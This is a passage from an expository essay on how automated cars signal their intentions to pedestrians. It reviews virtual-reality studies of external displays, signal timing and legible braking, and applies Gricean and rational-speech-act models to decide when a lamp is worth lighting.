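The software could also leave the lamp off until the car had passed Ben, but that would be nearly three seconds after braking began, when Anna can start to see the slowing for herself. Or it could stop the car before Ben, which would make the lamp's message true for both of them. To stop 2.5 m short of him, the car would have to brake at 3.5 m/s², the hardest rate in the passenger-comfort study. When the software can't tell whether a bystander wants to cross, braking harder seems better than relying on him to work out that the lamp is for someone else.

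### Several cars at once

A pedestrian facing two lanes has to combine signals from cars that may be doing different things. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in virtual reality with 45 people in their twenties (*Are eHMIs always helpful?*). Cars approached in both lanes at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart, and in every trial the cars in one lane yielded while those in the other did not. The cars in each lane displayed advice ("Walk" or "Stop"), a description of what they were doing ("Braking" or "Driving"), or nothing.

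The riskiest combination was a car that yielded in the far lane and one that did not yield in the near lane. Ye and colleagues counted a far-lane display as misleading if a participant then spent unusually little time watching the near cars and waiting for them. When the near cars had no display, "Walk" in the far lane misled 24 of the 45 participants, and "Braking" misled five. Misled participants were more likely to clear the near lane less than 1.5 s before a car arrived.

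The average wait was 11.7 s without displays. It fell to between 7.6 s and 9.5 s with displays in one lane, but rose to between 13.4 s and 15.0 s with displays in both. Each car may be following the maxims, yet together the cars give the pedestrian more to interpret than their motion alone would.

Wilbrink and Oehl (2026), in *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles*, found that signals on two cars did help when the cars agreed. Their 40 participants stood at the edge of a virtual shared space while automated cars approached from the left and the right at 20 km/h. Both cars, one of them or neither yielded. Some trials had no interface, and others had a cyan light band that pulsed for yielding, simulated augmented-reality glasses, or both. The glasses showed each car's planned path on the road and, once it began to brake, a white line where it would stop. These are the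 results when both cars yielded. (The stopping time, about 12.7 s into the trial, follows from the speeds and distances in the paper.)

| Interface | Average start of crossing | Compared with the cars stopping | Perceived safety out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9 s | 1.2 s after | 4.40 |
| Light band | 12.7 s | At about the same time | 5.25 |
| Glasses | 11.5 s | 1.2 s before | 6.05 |
| Both | 11.5 s | 1.2 s before | 6.48 |

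The light band reduced mental workload only when both cars yielded, whereas the glasses reduced it whatever the cars did. This is consistent with Ye and colleagues' results, since the cars in their two lanes always gave conflicting signals. Lights on several cars seem to help pedestrians when they agree but add to their workload when they conflict.

The glasses probably did better because they showed only the cars that mattered to the wearer and exactly where each would stop. But they were simulated, so they had none of the delays and errors of real ones. Since most pedestrians do not own such glasses, Wilbrink and Oehl favour combining them with lights on the car, which can signal to everyone else.

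Cars could also exchange data and display one joint message. Tran and colleagues tested interconnected interfaces with 32 people crossing a virtual two-lane road. An unconnected automated car that had stopped in the near lane projected a green zebra crossing onto the road, whatever was happening in the far lane. A connected car projected a red crossing while the far lane was unsafe and changed it to green when vehicles there had stopped too. If automated cars had stopped in both lanes, only one projected a crossing, to reduce clutter.

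Participants felt safer with the connected interfaces and crossed more cautiously, but the red crossing caused confusion and discomfort. Its designers meant it as permission to cross with extra care, but red normally means that crossing is forbidden. Telling participants about the connection beforehand made only a slight difference. A joint message also depends on the cars detecting human-driven vehicles correctly, so it needs more evidence than a signal about one car.

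### One signal for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers

Cyclists and drivers also see a car's signals, and may need them for different reasons. In *eHMI for All*, Colley, Kopp and colleagues (2026) placed 40 people in virtual reality as pedestrians, cyclists on a stationary bicycle and drivers with a steering wheel. Each encountered an automated car that yielded. The drivers met it at a junction where three cars each had to wait for another. In half the conditions, a cyan band on all four sides of the car pulsed to show that it was yielding.

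In all three roles, participants felt safer with the band, trusted the car more and found the encounter less demanding. On nearly every measure, the benefit did not differ significantly between roles or with the amount of distraction in the scene. Colley and colleagues conclude that one design can serve everyone. A single design would suit the maxim of manner, because separate displays for pedestrians, cyclists and drivers would be harder to read. But the car in these trials always yielded to the participant, so nobody saw the band pulse for someone else. A light visible from every side is most likely to mislead in that situation.

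Other results suggest that pedestrians and cyclists do respond differently. In an image-based survey by Brill and colleagues (2024), summarised by Lee and Domeyer, external interfaces made both groups feel more secure but made only pedestrians more willing to cross. A shared signal for yielding still seems the right starting point, because a car cannot always detect which kind of road user is looking at it.

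### Text, symbols, colours and sound

| Form | Likeliest misunderstanding | Useful distance | Who may miss it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Whether it describes the car or instructs the reader | Short, unless the letters are large | Young children, people with poor sight, people who read another language |
| Symbol | What an unfamiliar symbol stands for | Medium | People with poor sight, people used to other road signs |
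| Abstract light | What it means at all | Long | Blind people, anyone who has not learned it |
| Red or green | Whether the car or the pedestrian should stop or go | Long | Blind people, people with red-green colour blindness |
| Sound | Which car it comes from and whom it is for | Depends on traffic noise | Deaf people, people wearing headphones |

Text can be the most explicit of these, but only if people can read it in time. A person with standard vision can just make out a letter five minutes of arc high, which is about 6 cm at 40 m. Someone whose sight is half as sharp needs 12 cm. The word "STOPPING" in 12 cm capitals would be roughly 80 cm wide and fit on a bumper. With 3 cm letters, even a person with standard vision could not read it until the car was about 20 m away, which in the kerb example is two seconds after it starts braking.

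Readable text can still be unclear. In *Importance of Instruction for Pedestrian-Automated Driving Vehicle Interaction* (2021), a Japanese car stopped and then displayed "Ugokimasen", meaning that it was not moving. The researchers chose the phrase partly to avoid giving pedestrians orders, but recognised that, without an explanation, people might think the car had broken down and needed help. The message would be true and easy to read, but pedestrians would have to guess why it was relevant.

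A single word such as "Stop" is worse, because it could be an instruction to the pedestrian or a description of the car. This ambiguity may explain an odd result in Ye and colleagues' experiment. When the far cars displayed "Walk" and the non-yielding near cars displayed "Driving", only four of the 45 participants neglected the near lane, but 21 did when the near cars displayed "Stop". Some of them may have thought the near cars were stopping, although the experiment did not test this.

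Symbols avoid the language problem if people already know them. In *Teaching Cars How to Speak Human*, a dissertation from Delft University of Technology, Wesseling (2025) compared designs in different countries. In virtual reality, displays with symbols worked best for German participants, while symbols and human-like displays both suited Chinese participants. Another experiment compared familiar traffic signs and road markings with designs meant to draw on innate ways of thinking that all cultures might share. People in both countries found the familiar ones more intuitive. Pedestrians preferred designs based on traffic signs, and drivers preferred ones based on road markings.

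These familiar designs did not change how people made decisions or how long they looked, so the finding is mainly about understanding and acceptance. It still suggests that manufacturers should borrow from signs people know before trying to invent a universal language. Wesseling also tested adding car brands' own styling to the symbols and recommends against it, because it affected how well people recognised them. A signal for yielding is clearer if every company uses the same one.

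Colour is visible from further away than text, but it can be unclear whether it applies to the pedestrian or the car. At a traffic light, green means that the person looking at it may go. On the front of a car, it could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car is going. Red could be an order to stop or, like a brake light, a sign that the car is stopping. In each case, the pedestrian should cross under one reading and wait under the other.

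Designers have used red and green anyway. The interface in *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) shows the car's intention in solid red or solid green. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, a dome light turned from red to green when the car yielded. This signal works only if pedestrians treat it as a traffic light meant for them. In the survey by Bazilinskyy and colleagues, many more people were unsure about crossing in front of a plain green display than in front of a green "WALK".

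A signal that relies on red and green also excludes many people who are colour-blind. Traffic lights reduce this problem by giving each colour its own position, and a lamp on a car could reduce it by changing its pattern as well as its colour. Wilbrink and Oehl's study excluded people with red-green colour blindness and people over 45, so it cannot show how well their interfaces work for either group.

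Sound can reach people who cannot see the car. Colley and colleagues cite earlier research in which people with impaired sight preferred clear speech to other signals. But speech requires a shared language and is difficult to direct at one person. Tran and colleagues' review describes an experiment in which two cars gave spoken messages. When they arrived together, some participants heard only one message or thought they had heard an echo. Speech might therefore be of little use when several cars are talking at once.

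Using several forms at once can make a signal accessible to more people, but only if each form is enough on its own. The same review describes an interface that combined lights on the street, a printed hand on the car and a sound from a phone. Participants found it confusing and slow because they waited until all the signals indicated that they could cross. Wesseling suggests adding sound to the visual signal only in urgent situations. That would keep streets quieter, but blind pedestrians also need to know when a car is yielding in routine encounters, so some audible signal should be available then too, perhaps on request from the pedestrian's phone.

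### Learning what a light means

Researchers often recommend cyan or turquoise because neither has an established meaning in traffic, so pedestrians are less likely to mistake the lamp for a traffic light. But pedestrians then have to learn what the lamp means. A pulsing band of light does not resemble yielding, and as with Lewis's lanterns, the opposite convention, in which pulsing means the car will not yield, would work just as well if everybody adopted it.

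*Learning a Simple Directional eHMI* measured how much explaining the moving light changes its effect. Thirty people in virtual reality pressed a button when they felt safe to cross. Half had first watched a video of about three minutes explaining the light. When the car yielded, the light led people who had seen the video to press the button 1.35 s sooner, compared with 0.48 s sooner for those who had not.

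The people without an explanation caught up in one respect, the light's effect on how safe they felt. This effect was very small at first but grew with each encounter, and by the later trials it was at least as large as in the other group. With only 15 people in each group, the size of the difference is uncertain. The participants also met the same car dozens of times within an hour, whereas a real pedestrian might see one such car a week and another company's design in between.

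Showing a video to everyone who uses a street, including children and tourists, is not realistic. It would help more if all manufacturers used the same signal, because each encounter would then teach people what it means on every car. The much-studied pulsing cyan band may not be able to be that signal in the United States, where the draft federal rule would not allow it, so a common yielding signal there would probably need another colour or form.

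### When the signal should come on

In the kerb example, a lamp timed to the brakes comes on when the car is 40 m from its stopping point. If it came on a second earlier, the car would be 54 m away, and the pedestrian could not yet check the signal against the car's motion. If it came on a second later, the car would be 27 m away, and at least a quarter of the time in which a signal is most useful would have passed.

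Adults seem to benefit from an early signal. De Clercq's participants felt safe soonest when the display changed before the car began to brake. In *Deciding when to cross in front of an autonomous vehicle*, adults crossed sooner with an early light than with none, whether the car braked gradually or abruptly. Children aged 8 to 12 crossed at about the same time with an early light as with none, but a late light delayed them even though it was accurate.

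An early signal has its own drawback under the maxim of relation. When the car is 54 m from its stopping point, there is more kerb between it and the person it is yielding to, and so more room for somebody like Ben to be standing there. The signal also comes before the braking that would help to confirm it. Lighting the lamp as the brakes take effect seems the best compromise, since the signal then comes only about a second later than the early one.

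The best evidence that a badly timed signal can make behaviour riskier comes from drivers. Lee and Domeyer describe a driving-simulator study in Japan by Gwak and colleagues (2025), in which a platoon of automated trucks, fitted with an external signal showing that they were automated, merged onto a motorway. When the signal appeared at the start of the merge, drivers found it harder to avoid the merging truck and made more abrupt lane changes and other risky moves. When it appeared 300 m before the merging lane began, they found it easier to avoid the truck, with no loss of safety.

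At 80 km/h, 300 m gives a driver 13.5 s to change lanes or adjust speed. That distance does not apply to pedestrians, because a car 300 m from a crossing can seldom predict who will be waiting when it arrives. Gwak and colleagues' signal also conveyed status rather than a plan to yield. But pedestrians, like drivers, may respond abruptly to new information that arrives just when they have to act. A lamp that lights after a pedestrian has decided to let the car pass might prompt them to start crossing in a hurry.

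Designers also have to decide how a signal ends. The Japanese car displayed "Ugokimasen" until the pedestrian had crossed, then blinked the message twice, at two-second intervals, switched it off and drove away. The blinking warns that the car is about to move, which matters most to somebody who arrives while it is standing still. The researchers expected people to need an explanation of the blinking. Without one, a pedestrian might think it means they should hurry, so the car should check that the lane is clear before it moves, whatever it has displayed.

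*Assessing the impact of risk warning eHMI information content* reports that participants generally liked a display with three levels of risk, but had difficulty when it changed rapidly between levels. A display that showed only the low level performed about as well. A pedestrian with a few seconds to decide can follow one change from dark to lit more easily than a series of updates.

### Motion that is easy to read

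The maxim of manner applies to braking as well as to lamps, at least when engineers design the braking to be noticed. *Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* (2026) treats a car's motion as an interface and scores it with the same questions as the lights and displays. The motion it scores is a car slowing, stopping and rocking back slightly, as petrol cars usually do. For questions about the display, the method counts the whole left and right sides of the car as the display, since motion is easiest to see from there. A pedestrian at the kerb has a poorer view, because the car is coming almost straight at them.

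Motion avoids the problems of language and colour, but it does not help people who cannot see it, and it does not show whom the car is slowing for until late in the stop. Its clarity also depends on how the car brakes. In *Digital twin in virtual reality for human-vehicle interactions* (2023), participants crossed earlier when a car braked early and gently than when it braked late and hard. An external display affected their sense of risk more than the braking did, and hard braking felt even more aggressive when the display was off. Children and adults in the dome-light experiment also waited longer when cars braked abruptly.

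However, braking can be too gentle, as it was for the people who failed to notice a car slowing at 1.5 m/s². A car could brake both early and firmly. If the car in the kerb example braked at 3.5 m/s² from the same place, it would stop in about 28 m, which is 12 m short of its usual stopping point, and nearly two seconds sooner. The pedestrian would see the slowing more easily and have more room. But a car that stops 12 m away may seem to have stopped for something else, and if it then creeps forward, it may seem to be leaving. Stopping a few metres short is probably enough to show that the car is yielding without confusing the pedestrian.

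Cars can also signal by moving sideways. Yang and colleagues (2024), whose work Lee and Domeyer summarise, linked a driving simulator to a pedestrian simulator so that two people could respond to each other. Drivers moved away from pedestrians when they were not going to yield and towards them when they were. If pedestrians have learned this pattern, a car programmed to give them more room as it slows, as a courtesy, would suggest by braking that it will stop and by moving sideways that it is about to pass. A yielding car should therefore probably not move sideways.

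Small movements may not work as signals. Mohammad and colleagues (2024), also summarised by Lee and Domeyer, programmed a car in a driving simulator to slow down briefly as a "nudge" to a driver deciding whether to overtake. The nudges did not affect which gaps drivers accepted or how quickly they responded, perhaps because drivers could not perceive them in the simulator. A pedestrian would probably find such a nudge no easier to see. If a car 40 m away brakes at 1.5 m/s² for half a second, it loses less than 3 km/h, and a second later it is less than a metre behind where it would have been. A stronger nudge would be easier to see, but passengers would feel it and the driver behind would have to react, so a lamp is better for such an early, minor message.

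## Computing when a signal is worth giving

The car's planner, the software that decides how the car moves, has to choose between signalling with a lamp and with a change of speed. It scores each option and picks the one with the highest score, so it cannot apply a rule such as "be relevant" until somebody has turned relevance into a number. Psychologists and roboticists have built tools that do this for parts of Grice's maxims. The tools were designed for word games and robot arms, but the mathematics also applies to a car's lamp.

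### Scoring a message by what it does to belief

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, introduced the basis of the rational speech act model. In this model, a listener assumes that the speaker chose a message to be informative, and the speaker chooses it by imagining a listener who takes everything literally. The same two psychologists set out the general form in a later review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference* (Goodman and Frank, 2016). With the cost term that they add as a refinement, it looks like this:

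- Literal listener: L₀(w | u) ∝ P(w) if message u is true in situation w, and 0 if it is false
- Speaker: S(u | w) ∝ exp(α × [log L₀(w | u) − cost(u)])
- Listener who reasons about the speaker: L₁(w | u) ∝ S(u | w) × P(w)

Here P(w) is how likely the situation seemed beforehand, ∝ means "in proportion to", and α sets how reliably the speaker picks the best message.

Suppose a lit lamp is true only of a car that will yield, a dark lamp is literally true of any car, and a pedestrian starts out 60% sure the car will yield. A literal listener learns nothing from a dark lamp and stays at 60%. With α = 4 and no costs, a yielding car lights the lamp 89% of the time, because the lit lamp has a weight of 1 and the dark lamp 0.6⁴. A pedestrian who reasons about this will see a dark lamp and put the chance of yielding at only 15%. This result follows from assuming that the car is trying to be informative,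 whereas the earlier calculation about silence needed an assumed failure rate to get a similar one.

Signalling costs weaken the inference a pedestrian can draw from a dark lamp. If lighting the lamp costs 0.51 units, the same amount the car gains in informativeness, a yielding car lights it only half the time. A dark lamp then lowers the pedestrian's belief that the car will yield, but only to 43%. Goodman and Frank compare the effect of costs to Grice's maxim of manner, since speakers avoid long or awkward messages.

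Frank and Goodman tested their version on 745 people online. Each saw three objects that differed in features such as colour and shape, and divided 100 points among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a marked object, and a second on which object a speaker meant by a word such as "blue". A third bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured how much each object stood out. The model's predictions correlated almost perfectly with the first group's bets (0.98) and the second group's (0.99), though the second figure fell to 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100. The *Supplementary Materials for Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games* (2012) explain that the experiment held the effort of using each word constant and assumed a shared vocabulary.

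There is some evidence that the idea works for machines too. In *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025), people read a robot's planned actions step by step and guessed which of three goals it had. A strategy of choosing the more informative statements helped them.

Pedestrians may reason through fewer steps than the model allows. Goodman and Frank report that people mostly performed at chance in games that required deeper layers of "I think that you think", although about 15% of participants in one study seemed to manage them. Young children have trouble with some simpler inferences. In one experiment, most five-year-olds accepted "some of the horses jumped over the fence" when all had. Three-year-olds did better when the alternatives were simple objects they could see. This suggests that a child who has never seen the lamp lit will learn little from seeing it off.

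Speakers also tend to say more than is optimal under the model, such as "glasses and no hat" where "glasses" would do. Goodman and Frank think this may be a reasonable response to doubt about whether the listener will draw the inference. A designer who doubts that pedestrians will draw the right inference from braking likewise has a reason to light the lamp, even when the braking is obvious.

The model handles Grice's maxim of quantity well, but it needs an addition to handle relation. In its basic form, it would count a display of the car's battery level as informative. Goodman and Frank solve this by adding a topic and counting only information about that topic. For a pedestrian at the kerb, the topic would be whether this car will stop.

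The maxim of Quality causes more difficulty. Goodman and Frank's uncertain speaker averages a message's score over everything that might be true. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a car with even a one-in-a-billion chance of not stopping could never light a lamp that literally means "yielding". A modeller can avoid this by letting a lit lamp mean "99% likely to yield", but the car then scores better by lighting the lamp whenever the chance of not stopping is below about 12%. No designer should accept that threshold. It results from scoring a false message by how far it moves the pedestrian's belief from the truth, not by what then happens to the pedestrian.

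### Motion that reveals the goal early

A planner can score movement in a similar way. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguished two properties that engineers had tended to treat as one. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can infer it quickly and confidently from the motion. Experiments in the paper supported the prediction that the two properties can conflict.

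The longer journal version, *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014), illustrates this with a robot hand reaching for a green object beside a red one. A straight reach is predictable but leaves the target unclear for a while. A path that bends away from the red object looks odd but reveals the target sooner. The observer's inference in their model is

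P(goal | path so far) ∝ P(goal) × (weight of all paths to the goal that start this way) / (weight of all paths to the goal)

where each path has a weight of exp(−cost), so wasteful paths count for little. A planner can then score a whole path by averaging the probability of the true goal along it, giving the early moments more weight.

The car's possible goals are to stop for the pedestrian or to drive past. Braking hard is an inefficient way to drive past, so an observer who assumes the car is efficient will infer that it is stopping. Braking slightly harder than the stop requires can therefore be worth the discomfort, because it makes the car's goal clearer.

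The method needs a limit on exaggeration. In *Generating Legible Motion* (2013), Dragan and Srinivasa kept the robot's path within a "trust region" around what observers would expect. Exaggeration within this region made the robot's goal clearer, but beyond it people became confused and less confident about what the robot was doing. A car that stops 12 m short of a pedestrian may be outside such a region.

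Early planners also assumed that the observer could see everything the robot did. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016) dropped that assumption in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization* and modelled an observer with a particular viewpoint. Viewpoint matters at a kerb, where the pedestrian sees the car almost head-on.

Amann, Probst and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Behavior Planning for Implicit Communication using a Probabilistic Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction Model*, built a planner of this kind for cars and pedestrians. It considers many combinations of where the car could be and when, works out a smooth way of reaching each, and estimates whether the pedestrian would respond by crossing. The estimate at each moment is

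chance of crossing = β × Ψ(τ̇) + (1 − β) × Φ(τ)

where τ is the car's distance divided by its speed and τ̇ is how fast that changes. Φ(τ) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.2(τ − 5))) represents how acceptable the gap is, Ψ(τ̇) = 1/(1 + exp(−1.7(τ̇ − 0.5))) represents how clearly the car is yielding, and β shifts the weight between them. The form reflects evidence that pedestrians first judge the gap and, if they reject it, wait for pronounced signs of yielding.

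In the kerb example, with the pedestrian 2.5 m beyond the usual stopping point, Ψ is about 17% two seconds after the car starts braking at 2.4 m/s², and about 54% if it brakes at 3.5 m/s² instead. The planner treats the pedestrian as making a new decision at regular intervals, so a cue has to last long enough for them to notice it. Amann and colleagues took the parameters from earlier studies and demonstrated the planner in simulation, so they have not shown that real pedestrians respond as the formula predicts.

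The link between such planners and Grice is closest in Knepper, Mavrogiannis and colleagues (2017), *Implicit Communication in a Joint Action*. Knepper describes the general idea in a talk abstract: functional actions carry meaning through the context in which they occur, in tasks from passing somebody in a hallway to assembling something together. According to *Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Collaborative Transport* (2025), which traces the idea to conversational implicature, Knepper and colleagues formalised it as minimising the entropy of the possible goals. Entropy measures uncertainty in bits:

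H = −Σ P(goal) × log₂ P(goal)

A pedestrian who is 60% sure that the car will yield has 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and one who is 97% sure has 0.19 bits. An action that raises a pedestrian's confidence from 60% to 97% therefore communicates a lot, even if its main purpose is to slow the car.

This captures how a stop with nothing in the way can work as an implicature, because the pedestrian looks for a goal that would explain the stop. But entropy measures only how certain the pedestrian is. If they are 99% sure that the car will yield, entropy is equally low whether or not it will, so a planner must also check that the belief it produces is true.

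Newer driving models include communication in other ways. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026), a survey, describes game-theoretic planners that balance a car's own interests against making its intentions clear. *Pride and Prejudice* (2026) models how drivers communicate while changing lanes, with separate rewards for "inquiry" and "self-respect". The model predicted drivers worst without the inquiry reward, and including listening mattered more than including expression. If pedestrians are similar, a planner that scores only how well the car expresses itself leaves out much of the communication.

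### Counting only what changes the crossing

Suppose a friend is about to step into a busy street and there is time for one remark. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2021), in *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions*, use this example to show what is wrong with scoring messages by information alone. Mentioning a passing cloud could be as informative as mentioning an oncoming car. They compare three kinds of speaker, which maximise different things:

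- Belief: log P(w | u), how sure the listener becomes of the truth
- Action: log π(a* | u), how likely the listener is to take the action a* that the speaker has judged best
- Combined: Σ π(a | u) × R(a, w), the average reward R from whatever the listener then does

In the example, the action speaker might tell the friend, "Cross after that car passes!" The combined speaker might say, "Look both ways!", which leaves the friend to decide when to cross.

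Sumers and colleagues simulated these speakers in a game where a listener chooses between three objects whose colours and shapes are worth points. The speaker can send one message about what a feature is worth.

| Speaker | True messages | Listener picks the best object | Average reward now | Average reward if the listener keeps the belief in other rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 100% | 50% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
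| Action | 33% | 77% | 1.18 | 0.49 |
| Combined | 36% | 74% | 1.28 | 0.52 |

Speakers exaggerated when they cared about the listener's actions. If circles were worth 1 point, saying they were worth 2 could steer the listener to the right object. This helped in the current round but left the listener with a false belief for later ones. When Sumers and colleagues made the combined speaker consider more of the situations the listener might face, it became more truthful.

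A car company should score its signalling rule over all encounters, as the more truthful speaker did, because the rule will apply to every encounter and pedestrians will apply what they learn from one car to the next. The company faces the same temptation to exaggerate, since a "Stopping" lamp that overstates the software's confidence would get the pedestrian in a single encounter across sooner, and its message would usually turn out true.

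Decision theorists call the underlying idea value of information. A message is worth the difference between what happens if the receiver hears it and what happens if they don't, less the cost of sending it. If the pedestrian would do the same thing either way, it is worth nothing, however informative it is. *Where Do You Mean?* (2026) applies this to robots working in a team. Each robot compares physical actions, messages, questions and silence, and chooses the option with the highest value of

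estimated benefit to the team − cost of the option

The value of a message is its score minus the score of saying nothing to the same recipient. The robot may consider a message only if it has evidence for it, so the system never trades this part of the maxim of quality for speed. That seems right for a car as well.

People may doubt a message even when it is relevant to their decision. In *Planning with Verbal Communication for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Nikolaidis, Kwon and colleagues, 2017), a robot chose between working on a task and speaking. Commands to its human partner worked best and kept the partner's trust, but many participants doubted the robot's explanations of its own behaviour. This is only tentative support for "Walk" over "Stopping", because the robot shared a goal with its partner and its commands did not imply that other traffic would stop.

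| Tool | What it captures | What it omits |
|---|---|---|
| Rational speech act model | Quantity, and manner if messages have costs | Relation, unless the modeller sets a topic, and the harm that a false message does |
| Legible motion | Manner | Whether anybody needs the information, and the chance that the goal will change |
| Value of information | Relation and quantity | Quality, unless the score includes the harm from false messages or a rule excludes them |

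### Putting prices on the kerb example

Value of information gives the simplest rule for the lamp. The figures here are made up for illustration. Suppose the pedestrian at the kerb crosses once their belief that the car will yield passes 0.95. From the car's motion alone, that belief is 0.60 when braking starts, 0.80 after 1 s and 0.97 after 2.5 s. A signal when braking starts raises it to 0.99 at once, so the pedestrian sets off 2.5 s sooner.

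The signal also creates a risk, because the car may change its plan after the pedestrian has stepped out. Suppose that breaking the promise is as bad, on average, as making somebody wait 10,000 s. The rule is then to signal if

S − p × H > 0

where S is the time saved, p is the chance that the signal leads to a broken promise, and H is the harm in seconds. If p is 1 in 10,000, the expected cost is 1 s, and signalling at once is worth 1.5 s overall. If p is 1 in 1,000, the expected cost is 10 s and the car should stay dark. The two sides balance at 1 in 4,000.

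The value of p should include only the extra risk that the lamp creates, because if the car changed its plan after four seconds, it might endanger a pedestrian who had relied on its braking as well as one who had relied on the lamp.

Each row below changes one assumption and keeps the rest, with p at 1 in 10,000 unless stated.

| Changed assumption | Time saved | Expected harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
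| None | 2.5 s | 1 s | Signal (+1.5 s) |
| Chance of a changed plan is 1 in 1,000 | 2.5 s | 10 s | Stay dark (−7.5 s) |
| A broken promise costs 100,000 s | 2.5 s | 10 s | Stay dark (−7.5 s) |
| The pedestrian crosses at 0.75 | 1 s | 1 s | No difference |
| Motion takes 4 s to convince the pedestrian | 4 s | 1 s | Signal (+3 s) |
| The lamp lights 1 s after braking starts | 1.5 s | 1 s | Signal (+0.5 s) |
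| The passenger also saves 2.5 s | 5 s | 1 s | Signal (+4 s) |
| A bystander has a 1 in 2,000 chance of stepping out wrongly | 2.5 s | 6 s | Stay dark (−3.5 s) |

It can be best for the car to wait before signalling. Suppose the chance that its plan changes is 1 in 1,000 when braking starts but 1 in 10,000 a second later. The car should light the lamp after that second, when the signal still saves 1.5 s and the expected loss is 1 s. This is another reason to light the lamp when braking is confirmed rather than when the car first forms its plan.

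A very cautious pedestrian might need to be 99.5% sure. The lamp alone would not change this pedestrian's decision, because it raises belief only to 99%. The lamp and one second of visible braking would together raise belief to 99.6%, if the two are independent evidence. A planner that scored the lamp by itself would therefore wrongly reject it.

The break-even chance of 1 in 4,000 does not depend on the share of pedestrians who understand the lamp. If half of them ignore it, the average time saved falls by half, but so does the expected harm, because a false signal cannot mislead somebody who ignores it.

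The result depends far more on the harm assigned to a broken promise, and 10,000 s, less than three hours, is a low figure. If a death takes away 40 years of life, or about 1.26 billion seconds, then 10,000 s implies that only one broken promise in 126,000 is fatal, even before counting injuries. In the Leeds simulator, about a third of people were in the road when the falsely signalling car arrived. If one broken promise in 1,000 were fatal, the harm would be about 1.26 million seconds, and signalling at once would be worthwhile only if the chance of a broken promise were below about 1 in 500,000. The right figure also depends on the kind of failure, because a car that drops its plan to yield can usually still brake for somebody in its path, while one whose brakes have failed cannot.

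Adding the passenger's time to the benefit may be unfair, because the passenger gains 2.5 s while the pedestrian bears nearly all the danger. With several passengers and a queue of cars behind, the same calculation could justify a much greater risk to one person on foot. I think the planner should weigh the pedestrian's risk against only the pedestrian's own time, and treat time saved for everybody else as an extra benefit that can't justify more risk.

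The rule also gives the wrong answer if the car applies it afresh at every moment. Once the braking has convinced the pedestrian, the lamp adds nothing in that encounter, and even a slight drawback to lighting it would keep it dark. But if the lamp stayed dark during obvious stops, a dark lamp would become ambiguous again, so designers should use the calculation to choose a consistent policy rather than to decide each flash.

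### A display that responds to the pedestrian's intention

The calculation assumes that somebody is waiting to cross. In *External Human-Machine Interface based on Intent Recognition*, Sun, Shi and colleagues (2025) built a display designed to infer whether somebody is, and to light up only when the car's plan for who goes first seems to conflict with the pedestrian's.

Their software starts with what they call cooperative acceleration. From the car's side, this is how sharply the pedestrian would have to speed up or slow down to reach the point where their paths cross at the same moment as the car:

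a = 2(d − vT)/T²

where d is the pedestrian's distance from that point, v is their walking speed and T is the car's arrival time. Somebody 2 m away, walking at 1.4 m/s towards a car that arrives in 3 s, would have to slow down by about 0.5 m/s², so they are on course to go first. Sun and colleagues used 275 encounters filmed by drones at intersections without traffic lights to learn where the boundary lies between going first and giving way. The resulting classifiers were right about 95% of the time for pedestrians and 96% for vehicles.

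The software then measures how far each party is from its boundary, converts the distances into values between 0 and 1 (s₁ for the vehicle and s₂ for the pedestrian), and combines them:

cooperation score = s₁(1 − s₂) + s₂(1 − s₁)

The score is high when one party clearly means to go and the other to wait. The display stays off if the score is 0.9 or above. It lights up if both seem to be giving way, which could cause a deadlock, or if both seem to be going, which could cause a crash.

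When both parties lean the same way, the score cannot exceed 0.5, so the 0.9 threshold makes no difference. The threshold matters only when they lean weakly in opposite ways, and the published rule does not specify what the display does then. The formula is also hard to apply to a person standing still at the kerb, who has no arrival time unless the software assumes a walking speed.

Sun and colleagues tested the display in virtual reality with 32 people, who used a hand controller to cross a two-lane road. An automated car approached at 7 m/s (25 km/h) and either stopped 2.5 m away or drove past, while a human-driven car came the other way. The automated car had no display, a display that came on at a fixed distance of 25 m, or the adaptive one. The message was "WALK" when the car yielded and "DON'T WALK" when it did not.

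| | No display | Fixed distance | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car yields: time from first look to crossing | 6.9 s | 5.4 s | 4.8 s |
| Car yields: total time looking at the car | 5.8 s | 5.0 s | 4.2 s |
| Car yields: perceived safety out of 10 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 7.7 |
| Car yields: attention to surroundings out of 10 | 7.3 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Car drives past: time from first look to stopping | 3.0 s | 3.0 s | 2.2 s |
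| Car drives past: perceived safety out of 10 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 7.3 |
| Car drives past: attention to surroundings out of 10 | 7.1 | 6.0 | 7.2 |

People with the adaptive display crossed sooner than people with no display, and reported paying about as much attention to the rest of the street. The fixed-distance display seems to have distracted the people who saw it. When the automated car drove past, their average margin from the human-driven car was 2.9 s, compared with 3.3 s for people with the adaptive display.

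People started to cross 0.65 s sooner with the adaptive display than with the fixed one, but this advantage is less certain. With this much variation between 32 people, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance. The adaptive display also came on in every trial where the car yielded, so any benefit in those trials came from its timing and not from staying off. It stayed off in 15 of the 32 trials where the car drove past, presumably because people had already decided to wait.

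Showing a message only when the software estimates that the car and the pedestrian disagree about who will go first is a good demonstration of the maxim of quantity, but it makes silence ambiguous. A dark display means that the software estimates they agree, but it could be on either one going first. If a pedestrian misunderstands the car and the software fails to detect this, the display stays dark and nothing corrects either mistake. The display was never wrong in the experiment, so the results cannot show how often this would happen. The messages also told pedestrians what to do, and "WALK" appeared while another car was approaching in the far lane.

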